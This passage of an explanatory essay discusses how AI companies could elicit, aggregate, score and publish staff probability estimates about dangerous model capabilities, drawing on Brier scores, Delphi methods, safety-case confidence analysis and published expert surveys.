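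Staff may also skew their answers if they know the limit. Under the geometric mean of odds, one person who moved from 5% to 0.001% would pull the group's figure down to 9.2%, just under the limit. The same move would lower the mean only to 20.3% and leave the median unchanged. The mean is easier to push upwards, since someone who moved from 5% to 100% would raise it to 26.6%. The company could accept only answers between 1% and 99%, which would stop one person at 5% from pulling the geometric mean of odds below 13.5%. But it could then no longer distinguish 1% from one in a million, so this works better for questions about capabilities than about catastrophes.

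### Why it is hard to score the assessors

A company could better defend against strategic answers if it could check which assessors are usually right. The standard measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the model turned out not to have crossed the threshold, a person who had put the chance of crossing at 5% would score 0.0025 and a person who had put it at 90% would score 0.81. If the model had crossed it, they would score 0.9025 and 0.01 respectively.

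An assessor gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

This works much less well for rare events. Suppose each of 20 models has a 5% chance of crossing a threshold. One assessor correctly says 5% every time, and a complacent colleague always says 0%. There is a 36% chance that none crosses, in which case the colleague gets a perfect score. If exactly one model crosses, the careful assessor averages 0.0475 and the colleague 0.05. After 20 models, the company would have learned almost nothing about which assessor to trust.

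Hanea and colleagues add that scores from different sets of events are hard to compare because some events are harder to predict. Someone who always says 1% about events that happen 1% of the time averages about 0.01, but is no more skilled than a perfect forecaster of fair coin tosses, who averages 0.25.

Many AI questions also never get an answer. A company may add safeguards before anyone finds out whether the model could have done harm, or replace the model within a few months. The company could score predictions against its own later ruling, but staff would then score well by predicting what the executives will decide, and a dissenter would be marked wrong for disagreeing with them.

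A partial solution is to score people on related questions whose answers will become known, such as whether a model will pass 90% of the checks in a compiler test, or what time horizon METR will report. Hanea and colleagues caution that testing people's skill with probabilities takes many such questions, which would tire busy staff. Someone who predicts benchmarks well might still judge dangerous capabilities poorly. But the scores could help identify an assessor who gives a 1% chance to events that happen a third of the time.

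### Proposals for AI risk assessments

METR made the simplest proposal, which was that Anthropic add an option below 1% to its staff surveys or accept any percentage. Accepting any percentage is much better. If the 16 people in the example had to choose among below 1%, 1–50% and above 50%, the 15 who said between 5% and 40% would all still be in the middle group, and readers would know only that the average was between about 4% and 53%.

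Other researchers have used the full IDEA protocol on AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate each step of a possible attack separately, then focus their discussion on the steps where they disagree most. The experts don't have to reach a consensus or change their first estimates.

Collecting numerical estimates from experts can take a lot of work. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes one model of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses with ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability. Each expert has to provide 50 best estimates, with ranges and reasons. To reduce the work, the researchers skip factors that are already at least 85% likely without AI's help. An AI company with a launch date could not do this for every danger, but it could ask one or two questions about each danger it rules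 out.

Language models could do some of the work. *Scalable Delphi* studies panels in which they play the experts, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses one because other people can repeat the process and read the reasoning. Such panels may help to check an argument, but they can't show what a company's staff believe. A simulated expert can't know what a tester saw in a transcript unless someone has already written it down.

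Barrett and colleagues mainly ask how much confidence a whole safety case deserves. They examined part of an argument that a model is too weak to help with cyberattacks. All seven components of that part had to hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence that all seven hold requires about 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each, the probability that all seven hold is only about 70%.

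Few people could honestly claim 99.3% confidence in a judgment about how attackers will behave, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that an argument with a different structure might do better. For instance, if a company has two arguments, each 80% likely to be sound and each enough to support the conclusion, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%, provided the arguments are truly independent.

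Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers but thought that trying to do so improved the safety case, because it made people look for the weakest component and decide which doubts to investigate first. They recommend that outsiders join this search. They also suggest that companies show confidence levels to executives visually where possible, since many have a limited technical background. A chart with 16 dots, one of them far to the right, would make disagreement easy to see.

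Large panels outside the companies already publish estimates of this kind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations add no new AI safeguards. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues explain that such averages summarise what experts believe, not measured frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line they use for comparison.

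Saeri and colleagues also give a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes the uncertainty in the experts' average answer, though a hurried reader might take it for the range that contains nearly all their answers. It would shrink if more experts took part, even if they disagreed just as much. The researchers have released their data, so readers can check the spread of answers themselves.

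The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, mostly describes disagreement in words. The January 2025 edition says that some experts consider it implausible that people will lose control of AI, some consider it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This is more honest than an average because it preserves the minority views, but readers can't tell whether a third of the experts hold each view or only a handful do.

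A company could combine the two approaches in a few lines. For the 16 staff in the example, it could write: "We think it unlikely (10–20%) that the model has crossed the threshold. Our evidence is limited and our assessors disagree. Eight put the chance at 5%, four at 20%, three at 40% and one at 90%." It could then summarise the main reason for the highest estimate and explain why that reason did or did not change the decision.

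Anonymity is harder to protect among 16 colleagues than among 272 experts from many organisations, and the person who answered 90% may also worry about her number turning up in a lawsuit. An outside organisation could collect the answers and give the company only the estimates and the reasons, reworded so they don't identify anyone. The company could also publish the estimates grouped into ranges, with eight people below 10%, seven between 10% and 50%, and one above 50%. These ranges alone would fit any average from 7.5% to about 33%, so the company should print the exact mean beside them. In a team of three, even this would probably identify her, so the outside organisation might have to combine several teams' answers before anyone at the company saw them.
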